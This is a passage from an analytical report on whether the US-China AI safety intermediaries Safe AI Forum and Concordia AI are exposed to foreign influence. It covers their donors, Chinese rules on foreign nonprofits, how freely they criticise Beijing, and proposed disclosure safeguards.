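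Tallinn has therefore supported both contact with Chinese scientists and research for the agency that restricts China's access to chips. The list does not show what the researchers recommended, so the grant is weak evidence of hostility. He has also supported work on "governors" that engineers would build into AI chips to control how people use them. A Chinese official might well see these as a way for Americans to control chips remotely. The scientists in Venice, who included several Chinese signatories, instead had in mind mechanisms on chips that would let countries check each other's promises.

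A more direct example of paying to stir up fear of China comes from the pro-AI side. Domino Theory cites reporting by Taylor Lorenz in Wired that Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, paid influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". Many safety groups want tighter rules on those companies.

Another complaint, from the Chinese side, is that Western talk of safety serves to hold China back. Official Chinese texts come close to saying this. The Chinese version of the Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that 恶意阻挠 ("maliciously obstruct") other countries' AI development. The official English version has only "obstruct", which omits the accusation of bad intent. In China Daily nearly a year earlier, Zeng had opposed building "exclusive groups". The Chinese text of TC260's latest safety framework treats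 export controls and technological monopolies as risks in their own right.

These two texts criticize blocs of countries and trade restrictions, and neither accuses Western safety researchers of inventing dangers. The foreign ministry went further in September 2026, when it dismissed American AI leaders' calls to slow development as "fearmongering", though even that word suggests exaggeration more than a plan to keep China behind.

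Chinese readers could find support for the suspicion in Bessent's words. He said the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard, which makes safety sound like another name for American leadership. In May, according to Lawder, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead over China. Bessent is not a safety researcher, but people in Beijing may not distinguish carefully between a Treasury secretary and a Californian nonprofit when both use the word "safety".

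American critics fear that safety measures will help China, and Chinese critics fear that they will help the United States. Either group could be right, depending on the measure. A cap on the capabilities of the most advanced models would restrict the leading American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt Chinese developers more, because many of them depend on open release. At the Sanders forum, Zeng repeated his view that developers should stop building superintelligence for now, which would initially hold back American companies most. The Chinese scientists who signed the London declaration accepted delays to some open-weight releases.

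### Who pays the Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum's main known donors are American foundations and Tallinn. The table uses the donors' own figures.

| Donor | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, through FAR.AI | 2024 | $580,000 | General support |
| Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | The scientists' dialogues |
| Open Philanthropy | Undated | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy |
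| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | The scientists' dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | The scientists' dialogues |

These grants come to about $2.7 million. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided a little over four-fifths of it. None of the listed donors is Chinese. The total is a minimum, because it excludes any donor who publishes nothing. The Beijing and Shanghai meetings also had Chinese co-hosts, and it is not clear from a list of hosts who paid for the hotels and flights.

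Lyman does not name Tallinn but objects to donations from foreign billionaires like him. Lyman's proposed law might require the Forum to disclose Tallinn's grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has already published. The fund's 2026 list also includes just over $1 million from Tallinn for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Tallinn funds protest groups, export-control research and scientific meetings, so he evidently does not require his grantees to agree with one another. A critic could still use the PauseAI grant to portray the Forum as part of a campaign against American AI.

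As a US charity, the Safe AI Forum normally has to file an annual tax return, Form 990, and make it public. The return gives total income, spending and the pay of senior staff, but public charities may remove donors' names from the public copy. The donors' lists are therefore more useful than the tax return for checking foreign influence.

The Forum began as a FAR.AI project, so some of its early finances will be in FAR.AI's tax returns, though those returns need not show the Forum's money separately. FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on the page *We are committed to transparency*, along with its application for tax-exempt status. The Forum's first full year of independence was 2025. If it uses the calendar year, its return for 2025 was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension.

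### Concordia AI's legal form and income

Concordia AI's position is harder to establish from public descriptions. SCAI, the Singapore conference, calls it a social enterprise. The Bush China Foundation, an American body that promotes US-China relations, calls it a startup. The Centre for the Governance of AI lists it on its website as Concordia Consulting.

Chinese national law has no legal form called a social enterprise, so calling Concordia AI one does not show whether it is a company or a registered nonprofit. "Startup" and "Consulting" both suggest a company. Anyone who knew its registered Chinese name could probably check China's public company register, which usually lists a firm's legal form and shareholders.

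Some of Concordia AI's sources of income are known. DeepSeek paid it for a safety evaluation, and according to the Bush China Foundation, Tse has advised leading AI firms and think tanks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's regular rounds from 2024 to 2026 include no grant to the organisation. These facts do not show what share of its income comes from Chinese companies, foreign foundations or other sources, or whether losing one client would put it in trouble.

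Critics in both the United States and China could question Tse's career. He wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI. A Chinese critic might see him as importing an American company's ideas, and an American critic might be wary of a Beijing businessman with access to Western laboratories. Neither critic would have shown that anyone directs his work.

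### China's rules on foreign nonprofits

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, in force since January 2017, makes the police responsible for registering them. A foreign nonprofit has two main ways to work in mainland China: it can register an office under the supervision of an approved Chinese body, or it can work with a Chinese partner that files a notice with the police for each temporary activity. The partner must be a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation, so an ordinary company does not qualify.

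The law forbids foreign nonprofits to carry out or fund political activities in China. It also forbids Chinese organisations and individuals to accept funding from a foreign nonprofit that has neither registered nor filed. Scientific exchanges between research institutions come under separate rules.

A Chinese co-host might have filed on the Safe AI Forum's behalf for the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai, or the meetings might have counted as scientific exchange. The Ministry of Public Security publishes registrations and temporary filings online, so a Chinese reader could look for them.

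Concordia AI's options for foreign funding depend on its legal form. If it is a company, it can sell reports and evaluations to foreign clients, as other Chinese companies do. A grant from a foreign foundation would be more complicated, because the foundation would probably have to register or file in China first, even if it were an American charity that followed every American disclosure rule.

These rules also affect what people say. Organisers who will need permission for future meetings have a reason to avoid offending the authorities, even if no official tells them what to leave out.

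### Criticising Chinese policy from Beijing

Concordia AI does criticise Chinese policy, usually in mild terms. Its *AI Safety in China #21* described China's efforts to help developing countries build AI capabilities, then noted that details of how this would work "remain sparse". Concordia AI has also written that a new clause on AI created no new legal duties, and that an official action plan had no designated body to carry it out.

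All of these are complaints that a policy is vague or unfinished. A Chinese official could accept them all without giving up any of the policy's aims. They are still useful to foreign readers, because someone who knows that no one is in charge of a plan will not assume it is being carried out.

Tse writes much more bluntly about the United States. In a Time article, which his newsletter republished in part as Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, he attacked the "flawed logic" of Americans who use China's supposed indifference to safety as an excuse for a "reckless race to the bottom". Opinion pieces are normally sharper than newsletters, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The newsletter is also careful with official Chinese arguments. Issue 21 reports China's complaint about American technological protectionism without endorsing it, using the phrase "what China views as".

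Concordia AI's public testing platform does not score models for political censorship or for usefulness in surveillance, although American government testers have measured how often DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party narratives. Concordia could be leaving these subjects out because it fears the authorities, or because it specialises in other risks. Many Western safety groups also concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave censorship to others.

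Chinese companies seem easier to criticise than the Chinese government. Concordia AI has reported steeply rising biological risk in Tencent's models, and its framework for open-weight models advises developers to withhold some releases. That advice is a little bolder than it looks, because open models are one of China's main selling points abroad, but it had the backing of a Chinese company, Z.ai, which helped write the framework.

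Xue took a similar line when he spoke to Sanders. He said China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", but he named none and concluded that the system had supported China's progress in a balanced way. A listener in Washington could learn from him how Chinese regulation works, but would need to learn where it fails from someone else, ideally someone who does not need the approval of officials in Beijing.

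### Replies and safeguards

These documents do not directly accuse either intermediary, but their earlier statements address parts of the suspicion. According to the scientists' dialogues, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Concordia AI calls itself independent and says that DeepSeek could not review or change the findings it had paid for. Tse's article responds to the broader claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety.

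Statements like these are more convincing when outsiders can check them. The Forum could publish a single list of donors and amounts, which readers now have to compile from the donors' websites. It could also list what Chinese co-hosts contributed to each meeting, including venues and travel. Most readers would probably accept a Chinese laboratory paying for dinner and a hall if the Forum disclosed it promptly, but they might object strongly if they found out two years later.

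Paid work needs its own rules. FAR.AI consults for organisations that build frontier models. Its published policy is to charge them, so that it doesn't subsidise private companies, and it promises safeguards for its independence. Concordia AI could publish a similar policy covering all its clients, along with the share of its income that comes from each. Readers of its risk rankings could then see whether it depended heavily on a company it was grading.

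If Concordia AI announced its choice of tests before running them and explained any later changes, it could not easily favour a client by picking a convenient test afterwards. This would also reassure Chinese companies that suspect American tests favour American models. Test questions that would help an attacker would still have to stay secret.

The simplest safeguard at public events is to introduce speakers fully. If Sanders had told his audience that Xue advises China's State Council, his critics would have had one less thing to reveal. Publishing a complete transcript also helps. Readers can use Pekingnology's transcript to check what Xue said and to check Lyman's claim about export controls.

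Disclosing funders and clients can damage an intermediary's credibility, especially in China. A list of American foundations might reassure readers in Washington but make Concordia AI look like a foreign project to readers in Beijing, while a list of Chinese state clients would have the opposite effect. Pugwash lost credibility among Americans because they knew who its donor was. An intermediary funded by small grants from several countries would be easier to defend on both sides, but those grants take far more work to raise.

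Even if a Beijing organisation published its accounts and methods, readers would not know which criticisms it had decided not to print. They could partly make up for this by comparing its work with that of Chinese specialists who live abroad and have no permissions to lose.
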